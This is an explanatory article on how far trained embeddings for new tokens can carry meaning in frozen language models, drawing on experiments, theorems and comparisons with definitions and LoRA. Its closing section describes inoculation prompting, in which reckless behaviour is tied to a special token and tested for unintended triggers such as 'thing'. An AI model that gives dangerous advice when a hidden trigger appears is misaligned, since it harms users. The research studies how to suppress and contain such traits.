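Tarasov and colleagues measured how a vector's capacity depends on the model that uses it. They kept only the first few layers of several models, trained these shortened models briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage from removing layers, froze them, and repeated the one-token-at-a-time procedure. The table gives the average number of tokens recovered.

| Model (layers) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | All layers |
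|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B (24) | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
| Qwen3-4B (36) | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
| Qwen3-8B (36) | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 97 | 184 | 400 | – | 1,438 |

Capacity generally rises with depth. SmolLM2 is an exception, although the paper says the trend holds in every family: the complete model recovered fewer tokens than its first four layers did. This drop may reflect how hard the vector was to train, since the complete model had no repair training and recovered about 540 tokens on a smaller sample with a higher learning rate.

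Comparing models within a single family gives cleaner evidence on width. Tarasov and colleagues cut three SmolLM2 models to eight layers and recovered 42, 85 and 429 tokens from vectors of 576, 960 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. Between the second and third models, the vector's length roughly doubles, but its capacity increases fivefold. A wider model also has larger layers, which can do more with the vector.

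### Reciting a text and knowing what it says

A vector that makes a model recite an article about a tower stores the tower's height in the sense that the model can reproduce it as part of the text. But the training loss only rewards predicting each token from the ones before it, so the vector is trained to produce the height after the several hundred words that precede it in the article, not after "How tall is it?" *Memory Tokens* found no way to use its vectors for anything except reproducing the text, and suggests that the model itself would probably need fine-tuning before it could use them in other ways.

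A network can recite text from a vector without having learned to process language. Tarasov and colleagues replaced the weights in all of SmolLM2's layers with random numbers and kept only its trained embeddings. A single vector could still make this network recite 148 tokens of a book, compared with 335 for the intact model. The random layers can't have understood the passage in any useful sense. With enough freedom to choose the input, gradient descent can find one that makes even an untrained network produce the right sequence of outputs.

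Lack of room in the vector is therefore an unlikely explanation for the invented details about the Austral Tower. A builder's name, a height and an opening date take a few dozen tokens at most, and Llama-3.1-8B can recite hundreds of random words from a vector of the same size. The failure fits better with the results for soft prompts representing Wikidata entities. Frozen T5 could complete the facts in those prompts in one format but mostly couldn't use them to answer ordinary questions.

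A program could get around the problem by letting the model recite the article, then replacing the vector with the recited text before asking the question. The model would then answer from ordinary words, but it would have to write and then read the whole article, which gives up the advantage of a single vector.

A more direct approach is to change the vector's training objective. In a small experiment on SmolLM2-1.7B, Tarasov and colleagues trained vectors for 32-token passages to reproduce both the text and the early layers' hidden states, much as Token Distillation does for single words. When the model continued past the end of each passage, a judge model rated 10 of 16 continuations as coherent, compared with 8 of 16 for vectors trained on the text alone. The difference is only two passages, and the test didn't require the model to answer questions about what it had recited.

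## Why do unchanged layers limit what a new embedding can mean?

A new vector affects a model only through what the layers do with it. Take a vector of three numbers and a fixed matrix that reads the first two:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 5 \\ 7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix} = A\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 5 \\ 900 \end{pmatrix}.$$

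Everything after the matrix receives 2 and 5 whatever the third number is, so the model couldn't use a fact stored in that number. Training can't help, because changing the third number doesn't change the loss, which makes its gradient zero.

Real transformers probably have few blind spots of this kind. Each block adds its result to the vector and passes the sum on, so a later layer can still use a number that an earlier one ignored. A vector that makes Llama recite over a thousand tokens must also get a lot of information past the first layers. The tighter limit is which computations the layers have learned to perform on what they receive. With $\theta$ for the frozen weights and $e$ for the new vector, each choice of $e$ gives the model one way of continuing every prompt $x$ that contains the new token. Training can only choose from the set

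$$\mathcal{F}_\theta = \{\, x \mapsto p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x, e) \;:\; e \in \mathbb{R}^d \,\}.$$

This set is enormous, but the old weights fix it before anyone trains the new token.

### Facts as a sum of codes

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out what such a set can contain for a model small enough to analyse. Their artificial world has $N$ entities and $R$ relations, such as birthplace and occupation. Each relation assigns every entity one random attribute from a shared pool. Given an entity and a relation, the model must output the attribute.

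Many accounts of how transformers store facts put them in the layers. The embeddings are then just random labels, and the layers act as a lookup table with an entry for each of the $N \times R$ facts. In the geometric account of Ravfogel and colleagues, the facts are in the entity's own vector, and the layers only select the one that the question asks for. Each attribute $a$ has a code $v_a$, a list of +1s and −1s. With $g_r(s)$ for the attribute of entity $s$ under relation $r$, the entity's vector is

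$$e_s = \sum_{r=1}^{R} B_r\, v_{g_r(s)},$$

where the matrix $B_r$ places the code in the part of the vector that belongs to relation $r$.

Suppose that birthplace is relation 1, occupation is relation 2, and codes have three numbers. If the code for Warsaw is (1, −1, 1) and the code for physicist is (−1, −1, 1), then Marie Curie's vector is

(1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 0).

The last number is a slot for the question. The vector for "occupation" has a 2 there and zeros everywhere else. The attention layer adds the two vectors, which changes the last number to 2 and leaves the codes unchanged.

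A small feed-forward network then selects a code. If the question asks for relation $j$, the network computes

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{R} \bigl[v_{g_\ell(s)} - 2|j-\ell|\,\bigr]_+ - \bigl[-v_{g_\ell(s)} - 2|j-\ell|\,\bigr]_+,$$

where $[z]_+$ replaces every negative number with zero. For occupation, $j = 2$. In the second part of the vector, $|j-\ell|$ is zero and the formula returns the code unchanged. In the first part, the network subtracts 2 from numbers no larger than 1, so they all become negative and then zero. Only the code for physicist remains. To introduce a chemist born in Paris, one would write different codes into a new vector and leave the network alone.

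The theorem on embedding size is that one transformer layer can store all the facts this way with vectors of length

$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1,$$

and a feed-forward network whose width also grows in proportion to $R \log N$. The logarithm appears because a few extra numbers per code double the supply of codes that are different enough to tell apart. Doubling the number of entities therefore adds only six numbers per relation to each vector. This doesn't make the facts free. They have moved into the embedding table, which has a row for every entity, and the model needs about as many parameters in total as before.

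### A relation without a selector

This network never learned to select a person's native language, so it can't output Curie's even if her vector contains it. Suppose the vector has three spare numbers, and someone writes the code for "Polish" there. The sum above has terms only for relations 1 and 2, so no term uses those numbers. When asked for her native language ($j = 3$), the network subtracts 4 from the first code and 2 from the second, which removes both, and the output is zero. Writing "Polish" over the code for Warsaw would make the network output it, but only in response to the question that Warsaw had answered.

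A new relation can sometimes use an existing selector. If a token for "hometown" had a 1 in its last slot, the network would answer with the birthplace, using a computation it already has. But "native language" needs a computation that the network doesn't have, and no entity vector can add it.

The boundary is sharp because someone built this network by hand. A large language model, by contrast, has learned many relations and may treat an unfamiliar one as a variant of a familiar one.

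### Swapping the facts

Training alone produces a similar solution. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 entities and up to 16 relations. The models learned every fact once their vectors had 128 numbers, even with 16 relations, for which the formula above gives 1,153. In a control, the entity vectors kept their random starting values, so the layers had to store all the facts, and the models needed vectors of 512 numbers for 16 relations. A linear map for each relation could recover almost every attribute from an entity's vector in the main experiment, but did no better than chance in the control.

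The most relevant test for new tokens came next. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model and drew new random attributes for every entity. They did not train vectors for these new facts but computed them. With $W_r$ for the linear map that recovers the attribute for relation $r$, and $a_r$ for the vector of the new attribute, they took the shortest vector from which the maps would recover all the new attributes:

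$$s^{*} = \arg\min_{s} \lVert s \rVert_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad sW_r = a_r \text{ for every } r.$$

The frozen network answered questions about the new facts using these vectors with what the paper calls "substantial accuracy", although it had never been trained on those facts. The same procedure gave near-chance results in the control, whose layers had stored the old facts themselves. But retraining the control's entity vectors by gradient descent restored high accuracy in some settings.

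So new vectors alone can give a frozen transformer new facts. But the conditions were about as favourable as possible. The model had one layer, the questions had two tokens, all the relations had appeared in training, and training had rewarded the network for reading facts from entity vectors.

When the toy model's vectors were too small for their facts, its errors were mostly mix-ups between attributes of the same entity. With 16 relations and 48 numbers per vector, it answered 59% of questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave another attribute of the same entity, such as the birthplace instead of the occupation, which would happen less than 0.4% of the time by chance. But the builder Llama invented for the Austral Tower was not another fact from the article, which is a further reason to doubt that the tower's vector was simply too small for its facts.

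### Questions with several steps

A question such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" requires two facts, one about x and one about x's wife. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a model can answer questions with $k$ steps in any of three ways. The sizes in the table leave out constant factors.

| Method | Layers | Numbers per vector | Width of the feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly, with the facts in the layers | $k$ | $k + \log N + \log R$ | $NR$ |
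| Answer directly, with the facts in the vectors | $k$ | $R^k \log N + k$ | $R^k \log N$ |
| Write out each intermediate answer | 1 | $R \log N + k$ | $R \log N$ |

The second method requires each vector to contain the answer to every possible chain of questions. With ten relations and three steps, there are 1,000 chains. The third method avoids this because once the model writes the wife's name, it looks up her vector, which contains the next fact.

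A counting argument shows that a model that answers directly can't avoid both costs. If the layers contain $W$ bits and each vector $D$ bits, then

$$W \ge (R-1)\,N\log_2(N/e) - (N+R)\,D.$$

The layers must store any information that the vectors can't. In an experiment with 2,048 entities and vectors of 256 numbers, models that wrote out the intermediate answers were almost perfect even with four steps and 16 relations. Models that answered directly became much less accurate as the number of steps and relations increased.

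This trade-off is much milder for one new token in a large model, because the bound counts the facts about all $N$ entities. If only one entity is new, its vector needs to hold only the facts about that entity, and the old layers can supply facts about the others. To output the birthplace of a new building's architect, the model must extract the architect's name from the vector early enough for the remaining layers to look up the birthplace, or else write the name first.

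### Large models add facts on the way up

In the toy network, the selector comes right after the input. Ravfogel and colleagues checked where attributes become readable in five released models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. For each relation, they trained a linear map from the model's state at an entity's name to the output embedding of the correct answer, then tested it on other entities. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rank for the correct answer among the whole vocabulary, so a first-place answer counts 1 and a second-place answer counts 1/2.

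For people, the average score was 0.44 at the input and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually more than halfway up the model. For buildings in Llama-3.1-8B, the average score rose from 0.31 to 0.55.

Even 0.44 probably overstates how many facts are in the input vectors. Parts of a name hint at a person's country and language, as the E-BERT experiments showed, and a guess at gender is often right. A linear map's success also doesn't prove that the model itself uses the same information.

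Ravfogel and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a small model they trained from scratch on similar facts. The model had one layer and a vector for every word. The linear maps recovered 71% of attributes at the input but only 52% after the layer. When every entity had its own token, the maps recovered over 97%, apparently at the input. So input embeddings can store facts if the model learns them there. In large models, most names span several tokens, so a name has no single input vector in which to store a person's birthplace. That may be why the layers learned to supply it later.

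Earlier studies call this process enrichment. Once attention has combined the pieces of a name at its last token, feed-forward layers add information the model has learned about the entity. At the end of the prompt, the model extracts the requested attribute from the resulting representation.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) measured how much processing this takes in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They copied the state at the name after some layer into all later layers, so that the name got no further processing. Llama 3.1 8B still answered correctly when they did this after layer 4.6 of 32 on average, and Qwen3 8B did so after layer 8.0 of 36.

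They then looked for the layers needed before that point. To rule a layer out, they gave it the states of a different entity, such as Bill Gates, and checked that the answer stayed "German". The shortest route they found averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step, so most facts need processing by several layers. About 80% of the facts also had a second, deeper route, so no particular set of layers is essential.

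Processing at the name can stop this early, even though the linear maps worked best at much later layers, because the two tests measure different things. When Hochman and colleagues stopped processing at the name, it continued at the other positions, which could extract an attribute that a linear map could not yet read.

In another test, which comes closer to adding a new embedding, they took the finished state at the name and put it into every layer from the first one up. Llama still gave the correct answer for 63% of the facts and Qwen for 37%, so one fixed state can often replace the gradual process. But they restored that state at every layer, whereas a new input embedding enters once and the layers then change it.

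For a new token $w$, the state after $\ell$ blocks is

$$h^{\ell} = e_w + \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} F^{i}(h^{i}).$$

For a known entity, the terms $F^i$ add facts from the model's weights. The weights contain no such facts about an entity that was absent from the training data, so it seems that $e_w$ must supply them in a form that later layers can use, and that they must remain usable after the early layers add their own output. If the vector resembles that of a tower, those layers may add what they associate with towers in general. This is an inference from how models process known entities, and none of these experiments trained a vector for an unknown one. One could test it by training an input vector to reproduce the enriched state of a known building, changing a single fact in that state, and training a second vector to reproduce the changed state.

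### Theorems about soft prompts

Researchers have studied the same limit for soft prompts. Many of their theorems cover long prompts, or prefixes with separate trained vectors at every layer. Such a prefix can imitate any soft prompt of the same length, so if no prefix can do something, no single vector at the start of the input can either. But a proof that a long prompt can do something doesn't show that one vector can. In experiments, *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) also found that training only the input vectors gave significantly worse results than training a prefix at every layer.

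Petrov, Torr and Bibi, whose frozen toy transformer could sort but not count repeats, derived a limit on what a prefix does to attention. If one vector $s$ stands in front of the text, the attention output at position $i$ changes from $o_i$ to

$$o_i' = (1-\alpha_i)\,o_i + \alpha_i\, W_V s,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention that goes to $s$, and $W_V$ is a frozen matrix. Suppose a position gives 60% of its attention to "red" and 40% to "car". If the new vector takes half, "red" gets 30% and "car" gets 20%, and the ratio is still three to two. The vector can weaken the existing output and add something to it, but it can't make this position attend more to "car" than to "red". Petrov and colleagues concluded that prefixes bring out skills the model already has and can't teach it new ones.

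This limit applies to a single vector placed before the text. A new word in the middle of a sentence is slightly less limited, because its vector also determines what its own position attends to. For example, after "the red car", a new token could attend more to "car" than to "red" and pass that information on to later positions.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, object that the argument holds for one layer but not for a deep model. Whatever the prefix adds in the first layer changes the input to the second, which changes which tokens attend to which in that layer. They compared attention in the last layer of Llama-2-7B-chat with and without a trained prefix and found large changes, even after leaving out the prefix positions. In Qwen2.5-3B, they measured the similarity between the layer 18 states and those of the original model, with 1 meaning identical. It was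 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors and 0.80 with 64, compared with 0.998 for LoRA.

The attention maps cover only two texts, and the similarity scores measure states rather than attention. The objection holds without this evidence, because a proof about one layer doesn't determine what happens in the next. It removes one explanation for the limits of prefixes but not the limits themselves, since a prefix that can disturb attention in later layers can't necessarily produce every attention pattern there. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the limits to the share $\alpha_i$, because a long prefix takes so much attention that the input gets lost, while a short one has little effect on a long input.

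### What no prompt can fit, and what some prompt can

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved that for a single transformer layer, under mild conditions, there are pairs of training examples that no prompt of any length can fit. The two examples start differently but end in the same token, and the correct outputs at that token differ. The prompt's contribution to that token has the same direction in both examples and differs only in strength. The examples can be chosen so that they require this contribution to lie in two ranges of directions that don't overlap, so no prompt can satisfy both.

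An experiment with a small random layer confirmed this limit. Beyond a certain length, longer prompts stopped reducing the error, whereas LoRA on the feed-forward weights brought it almost to zero. A second proof shows that some sets of $n$ examples need at least $n$ prompt vectors in a one-layer model. Both limits apply to a single vector, but neither proof extends to a model with many layers.

For deeper models, Wang and colleagues proved a weaker result that depends on the size of the prompt vectors. If no layer can magnify small differences in its input, then different inputs always give different outputs, so no prompt can make two different inputs give the same output. Larger prompt vectors can break this condition. When they trained soft prompts for LLaMA 7B, the vectors kept growing until the loss levelled off. This fits the theorem and resembles the growth of new-token vectors in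 several earlier experiments, but it doesn't show that the limit ever applied to LLaMA.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) shows that a prompt of any length can add only a limited amount of new information to a transformer. The number of separate items the model can memorise from the prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Both limits also apply to a single vector.

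Some positive results can seem to contradict this. Wang and colleagues proved that there is a single transformer that, given the right prompt, can approximate any function that doesn't change too abruptly. They round all inputs and outputs to a grid, number every function on the grid, and build a transformer that contains all of these functions. The prompt only supplies the number of the function to use.

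Such a prompt can be very long even for tiny inputs. If each input has two tokens of two numbers each, and each number is rounded to one of ten values, there are $10^4$ possible inputs and $10^4$ possible outputs, which gives $(10^4)^{10^4} = 10^{40{,}000}$ functions. A prompt vector of two such numbers has 100 possible values, so giving each function its own prompt would take prompts of 20,000 vectors. The transformer also learns nothing new from the prompt, since its weights contain every function from the start.

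Proofs of this kind rely on particular weights that training may never produce, as *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) points out. That paper extends the idea to transformers with random weights, but the accuracy depends on prompt length. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey, adds that such a guarantee doesn't mean training can find the right prompt. None of these positive results covers a single inserted token.

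### One coin and two coins

An experiment by Genewein and colleagues shows how close a reachable and an unreachable task can be. They trained a small transformer to predict coin flips, with a new coin of random bias for each sequence. If a sequence has had $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the best estimate of the probability of heads is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

They then froze the model and trained six soft-prompt vectors for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. These vectors made the model's predictions optimal, which no six ordinary tokens could do. For example, one head in six flips gives an estimate of 25%, and later flips still change that estimate. The trained vectors could evidently put the model into a state that six real flips could not.

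In the second task, half of the sequences came from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and half from one that lands heads 80% of the time. After six heads in ten flips, the coin is very likely the 80% one, so an ideal predictor would give heads a probability of 76%. The original model would give 58%, because it treats every bias as possible.

Ordinary flips can't make the model consider only these two coins. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, its belief about the bias $\tau$ is proportional to $\tau^h(1-\tau)^t$, which has a single peak, but the task requires two peaks with nothing between them. This argument doesn't strictly rule out a soft prompt, because a trained vector is not a flip. In the experiments, however, neither six nor 25 vectors reached optimal predictions, while LoRA and full fine-tuning did. Genewein and colleagues didn't report a test with one vector, but it would be surprising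 if one did better.

The frozen model could predict each coin separately but lacked a way to select between them. So a task made of two familiar parts can still require a computation that the layers don't perform.

Soft prompts also worked quite well on the two-coin task with an untrained transformer, just as transformers with random layers could learn to add numbers. However, the untrained model's predictions were not optimal even within the 50 flips used in training, and they got worse quickly after that.

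### A new token as a mixture of old ones

Pethkar and colleagues propose a more optimistic account, in which a new token is a mixture of a few old ones:

$$e_w = \sum_{v} a_v\, e_v, \qquad \text{with at most } s \text{ of the weights } a_v \text{ different from zero.}$$

If $s = 1$ and the weight is 1, the new token is an exact synonym of an old one, and training only has to find out which. The proposal comes with theorems on how many examples this takes, based on several assumptions:

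- The next token depends only on the current one.
- New tokens never follow old tokens or one another.
- After any token, each possible next token has a probability of either zero or at least $c$.
- All new tokens are equally common in the training data.

For $m$ exact synonyms and a vocabulary of $T$ old tokens, training can identify all the right ones with probability $1 - \delta$ from

$$N \ge 8m \left(\frac{\ln c}{\gamma}\right)^{2} \bigl(\ln(2mT) - \ln \delta\bigr)$$

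examples. Here $\gamma$ measures how different the predictions after any two old tokens are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the most similar pair. If $\gamma$ is larger than $-\ln c$, the squared factor becomes 1. With one new token, Llama's vocabulary of 128,256, $c = 0.001$, $\gamma = 1$ and a 5% risk of error, this comes to about 5,900 examples. Doubling the vocabulary would add only about 265. But real vocabularies contain near-synonyms, and $\gamma = 0.1$ would raise the number to about 590,000. Pethkar and colleagues reply that one can treat similar tokens as a group. In their multiplication experiment, about 500 examples were enough for good results, so the bound is far from tight.

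For true mixtures, they also assume that a small change in the vector changes the predictions only a little. The number of examples per new token then grows in proportion to $s$ and depends only weakly on vocabulary size.

Their tests fit the proposal. After training on 3,000 sentences containing 100 invented words, Llama-3.2-1B predicted new sentences with those words about as well as the original model predicted similar sentences with real words. When they added Arabic tokens to Qwen2.5-3B and trained on 1,000 texts, embedding-only tuning reached a loss of 2.82, compared with 3.95 for LoRA. But the invented words stood in for real ones, such as "glor" for "broccoli", and Qwen could probably already process many of the Arabic words as sequences of smaller tokens. In such cases, a mixture of old token embeddings is likely to represent the new token well.

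The tests also don't show that the mixtures use only a few old embeddings. A vector in Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 numbers, so any vector can be written as a mixture of 3,072 old embeddings if those embeddings are linearly independent. The claim is therefore informative only if $s$ is much smaller than 3,072. To check this, one could replace a trained vector with the best mixture of 20 old embeddings, for example, and see whether the model can still multiply.

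The layers also don't process the average of two words' embeddings as the average of the words' meanings. Models mostly failed to define medical words from the average of the words' subtoken embeddings, even though each average mixed only a few old tokens. The right weights for mixing old embeddings may therefore have little to do with how people would combine the meanings.

For new facts, the assumption about the current token is the most serious problem. Pethkar and colleagues extend the theory to longer contexts, but these all end in the new token, so the theory covers only the word that comes right after it. Most facts about an entity appear further from its name. In "◇ opened in", for example, the model has to predict the year after "in".

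### New combinations and new readers

The mixture account and the geometric account suggest different tests of what a frozen model can learn. If a mixture of a few old tokens reproduces a new token's vector, that would show that the new token reuses existing words. But a new vector could also combine existing features in a way that no small set of words does, as the computed vectors in the swap test may have done. The frozen network could use those vectors because it already had a selector for every relation.

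By this standard, an invented building is not a very new concept. Llama has learned to give the locations and opening dates of thousands of buildings, so it needs only new values for familiar kinds of fact. Its difficulty with the Austral Tower may therefore come from getting those values to the right layers in the right form, rather than from being unable to read them. A concept that calls for a new kind of answer is harder, because the unchanged layers would have no way to produce that answer even from an ideal vector.

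One could separate these cases with the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues by training it on 15 relations, freezing it, and then training only the entity vectors and the vector for a sixteenth relation. If this failed no matter how long the vectors were, but worked after unfreezing the feed-forward network, the missing selector would be the likely cause. If it worked with the layers still frozen, the selectors that training produces would be more flexible than the one in the proof.

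## What changes when the prompt or the weights do part of the work?

A frozen model that can't get a new word's meaning from one trained vector may still get it from a definition in the prompt. Developers can also change the layers that process the vector. The table compares the options.

| Method | What it adds or changes | Cost of adding a meaning | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context definition | Ordinary text in the prompt | Writing the definition | Reading the definition again |
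| New token | One row of the embedding table | A training run | One token |
| New vocabulary | Many or all rows of the table | A long training run | None, and texts may get shorter |
| LoRA | Small matrices inside the layers | A training run | Loading the matrices, which affect the whole prompt |
| Generated LoRA | The same small matrices | One pass through a separate network, which needs its own training first | The same as for LoRA |

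### A definition in the prompt

A definition of 30 tokens takes up 30 positions, each with its own vector in every layer, and later tokens can attend to any of them. The definition is also in ordinary English, which the layers have learned to process. These two properties probably explain why Llama recast pupils' mistakes more consistently with the definitions of recasting in its prompt than with a token trained on those definitions.

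*WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2023) measured how well the models of the time could use a definition of an invented word. It started from pairs of sentences that differ in one word, which decides what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. *WinoDict* replaced the deciding word with an invented one, such as "plested", and added a dictionary definition, producing 496 puzzles.

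The model didn't have to write an answer. With $x$ for the text before the pronoun, $o_1$ and $o_2$ for the two candidates, $y$ for the rest of the sentence and $d$ for the definition, the test computed

$$\ln P(y, d \mid x, o_1) - \ln P(y, d \mid x, o_2)$$

and took the first candidate as the answer if the result was positive. The table gives the accuracy of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and five solved examples in the prompt. The two columns are the two collections that the sentences came from, and guessing would score 50%.

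| What PaLM reads | Winograd | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Original word | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Invented word, no definition | 52.0 | 51.9 |
| Invented word, definition before the sentence | 72.2 | 62.7 |
| Invented word, definition after the sentence | 78.6 | 68.5 |
| Invented word, synonym after the sentence | 88.4 | 78.2 |
| Familiar word, new definition after the sentence | 75.6 | 60.4 |

So PaLM scored about 17 points lower with invented words, even with a definition. Some of that drop comes from the puzzles themselves, because people also did worse with the invented words. They scored 91.7% and 83.3%, compared with 96.5% and 94.0% in an earlier study of the original sentences.

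A synonym recovered more than half of the accuracy PaLM had lost, so much of the difficulty was in connecting the definition to a concept PaLM already had. Every definition belonged to an existing English word, so a model could solve the puzzle by finding that word. Eisenschlos and colleagues also wrote 20 puzzles around meanings with no single English word, such as wearing a piece of clothing for the first time. PaLM scored 76% on these, but 20 puzzles are too few to show that it handled new concepts equally well.

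### What current models do with new words

PaLM did worse on familiar words with new definitions than on invented words. Current models seem to do much better on such words, although no one has tested them on the same puzzles. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests them on documents that give familiar words a special meaning, as contracts often do. On a set of synthetic questions, adding the document's definition raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash from 70% to 97%. A definition that another model drafted from the document raised it to 95%, while one that DeepSeek wrote from prior knowledge raised it only to 71%. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from the information from the document, rather than from having extra text about the word.

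Models get less from a single example sentence. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 new Korean words and tested 21 models on them, separating words from before each model's training cutoff from those that came after. For words that appeared after the cutoff, the 13 commercial models gave a correct definition 11% of the time from the word alone and 31% with one sentence that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newest, went from 19.5% to 41.5%. Only 237 of the words date from 2025 or 2026, so the newest models' scores are based on few words. Choosing the right word to fill a gap in a sentence was far easier, at 83% correct.

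Kim and colleagues also asked the models how a word was formed, for example by shortening a phrase or joining two words. Adding the correct definition raised the commercial models' accuracy from 48.5% to 59.3% for words from after the cutoff, but only from 53.9% to 57.2% for older words. Kim and colleagues infer that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct. The models could define only 35% of the older words unaided, so most of the definitions should have added information. This weakens the simpler explanation that accuracy rose little because the models had already learned what the words meant.

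The effect of an in-context definition also depends on the rest of the prompt. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) reports that redefining a word strongly changed how a model completed later sentences, but that a sentence placed between the redefinition and the completion could alter this effect. The same sentence had little effect without the redefinition.

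When Hewitt and colleagues explained a new word with ten examples in the prompt, the large Gemini models learned it much better than the small Gemma model did. A trained vector may therefore be most useful when the model is small or when every prompt would otherwise need the same long explanation.

### One vector against LoRA

Park and colleagues found that a new token did better than LoRA, even though LoRA changes the layers themselves and so should be able to do at least as much as a vector at the input. They trained Mistral 7B to give short answers and, separately, child-friendly ones, using the same 1,030 questions, loss and settings for both methods. The token had 4,096 trainable numbers, while LoRA had 3.4 million across the attention layers.

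Mistral's answers averaged 303 words by default and 53 with the token, close to the 41 words of the training answers. With LoRA they averaged 346, because the model sometimes repeated sentences until it reached the length limit. The median LoRA answer better reflects the typical length, but at 76 words it was still longer than the token's average. For child-friendliness, answers with the token scored 6.1 out of 10 and those with LoRA 5.7, compared with 3.0 for the original model.

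Each pass through the training data took about 50 minutes for the token and 80 to 90 minutes for LoRA. The time saved is small given that the token has 832 times fewer parameters, because training an input vector still requires sending gradients back through every layer.

Matched settings can favour one method. The optimizer, AdamW, changes each parameter by an amount that depends mainly on the learning rate and hardly on gradient size, so a rate that suits one vector may be far too high for millions of parameters that act in every layer. That could explain the repetition, which looks like the result of a bad training run. Park and colleagues say they didn't search for the best LoRA settings and that this limits the comparison.

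The prompts also differed. The token always appeared in "Give me a ___ answer", while the LoRA model got the plain question. Even the ordinary word "accurate" in the blank shortened Gemma's answers, so the sentence around Mistral's token may have caused part of the effect attributed to the token.

Park and colleagues also argue that a token is more flexible because the model behaves normally on prompts that don't contain it. A program can get the same result with LoRA by leaving the matrices out for those prompts. But it can't easily apply LoRA to only one part of a sentence, or put "not" in front of it, as it can with a token.

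The comparison covers two styles that Mistral could already produce on request, so it isn't evidence that a vector can replace LoRA for tasks the frozen layers can't do. One such task is counting repeated numbers, which a toy transformer learned through LoRA but not through a trained prefix.

### A token that is present while the layers change

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained a token on a frozen model and then fine-tuned the model's layers with the token in the prompt.

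Inoculation prompting is a way to teach a model one thing from a set of examples without teaching it another. Suppose a developer's training answers about extreme sports contain useful historical background but also reckless advice. The developer adds an instruction such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice" to each reckless example. The model associates the recklessness with the instruction and shows less of it when the instruction is absent. However, any user can bring the recklessness back by typing the instruction.

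Africa and Holmes replaced the instruction with a token that no typed text can produce:

1. They trained the token's input and output embeddings on the frozen model, starting from the embeddings of "thing". The training data came from about a thousand requests, each with a reckless and a safe answer. The questions asked, for example, whether an answer contained the token's quality or which of two answers had more of it.
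2. They put the token, with no other text, in the system prompt of the reckless examples and fine-tuned the model with LoRA. The other half of the 5,000 examples had only the historical background. The token's embeddings stayed fixed.
3. They deleted the token's embeddings before deployment.

They tested this on versions of Qwen, Gemma and OLMo with 27 to 32 billion parameters. After training with the English instruction, putting that instruction in the prompt made 32% of Qwen's answers to unrelated questions harmful or otherwise misaligned. After training with the token, the figure was 0.1%, and Qwen still gave historical background in 98.5% of its answers about sports.

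To see how much the token did by itself, Africa and Holmes put its embeddings into the original model, before any fine-tuning. With $y^+$ for the reckless answer to a request $x$, $y^-$ for the safe one and $z$ for the system prompt, they measured

$$\text{lift} = \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid z, x)}{p(y^- \mid z, x)} - \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}.$$

The English instruction had a lift of 4 to 14, meaning it multiplied the odds of the reckless answer over the safe one by between about 50 and a million. The token had a lift of 0.6 to 1.6 on Qwen, which multiplied the odds by about two to five, and no lift on Gemma. On OLMo it had no more effect than other one-word prompts, including "thing". After fine-tuning, the same vector had a lift of 32 to 72. Fine-tuning didn't change the embeddings, so nearly all of this effect comes from what the layers learned to do when the token was present.

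The frozen models could still use the token to judge whether an answer was reckless, and on most tasks they answered the recognition and comparison questions correctly at least 93% of the time. But they didn't show the trait in their own answers when the token stood alone in the system prompt. That test compared the token with a full English sentence, which is a clearer instruction than a single word. The bare word "reckless" would have been a fairer comparison.

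The models' own explanations of the token didn't reveal what it did. When Africa and Holmes asked for the meaning of the sports token, the most common answer was "imbalance" from the frozen Qwen, "understand" from Gemma and "entity" from OLMo. Qwen's answer was only sometimes "risky" or "careless".

Training the vector still mattered, because it affected which other inputs could set off the behaviour. In a control, the token kept the embeddings of "thing" and the rest of the procedure stayed the same. The English instruction had hardly any more effect than it had with the trained token, but typing "thing" brought back most of the recklessness in Qwen and Gemma. With a random vector, typing the letter "z" brought back some of it in Qwen.

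Africa and Holmes also compared the model's internal state after the token with its states after about 1,040 typed prompts. They divided the distance to the nearest typed prompt by the typical distance between neighbouring prompts. On the frozen models, this ratio was 3.5 for Qwen, 0.8 for Gemma and 1.3 for OLMo. After fine-tuning, it was 7.9, 2.7 and 22.4. So on Gemma and OLMo, the token became distinct from ordinary text only after fine-tuning changed the layers.

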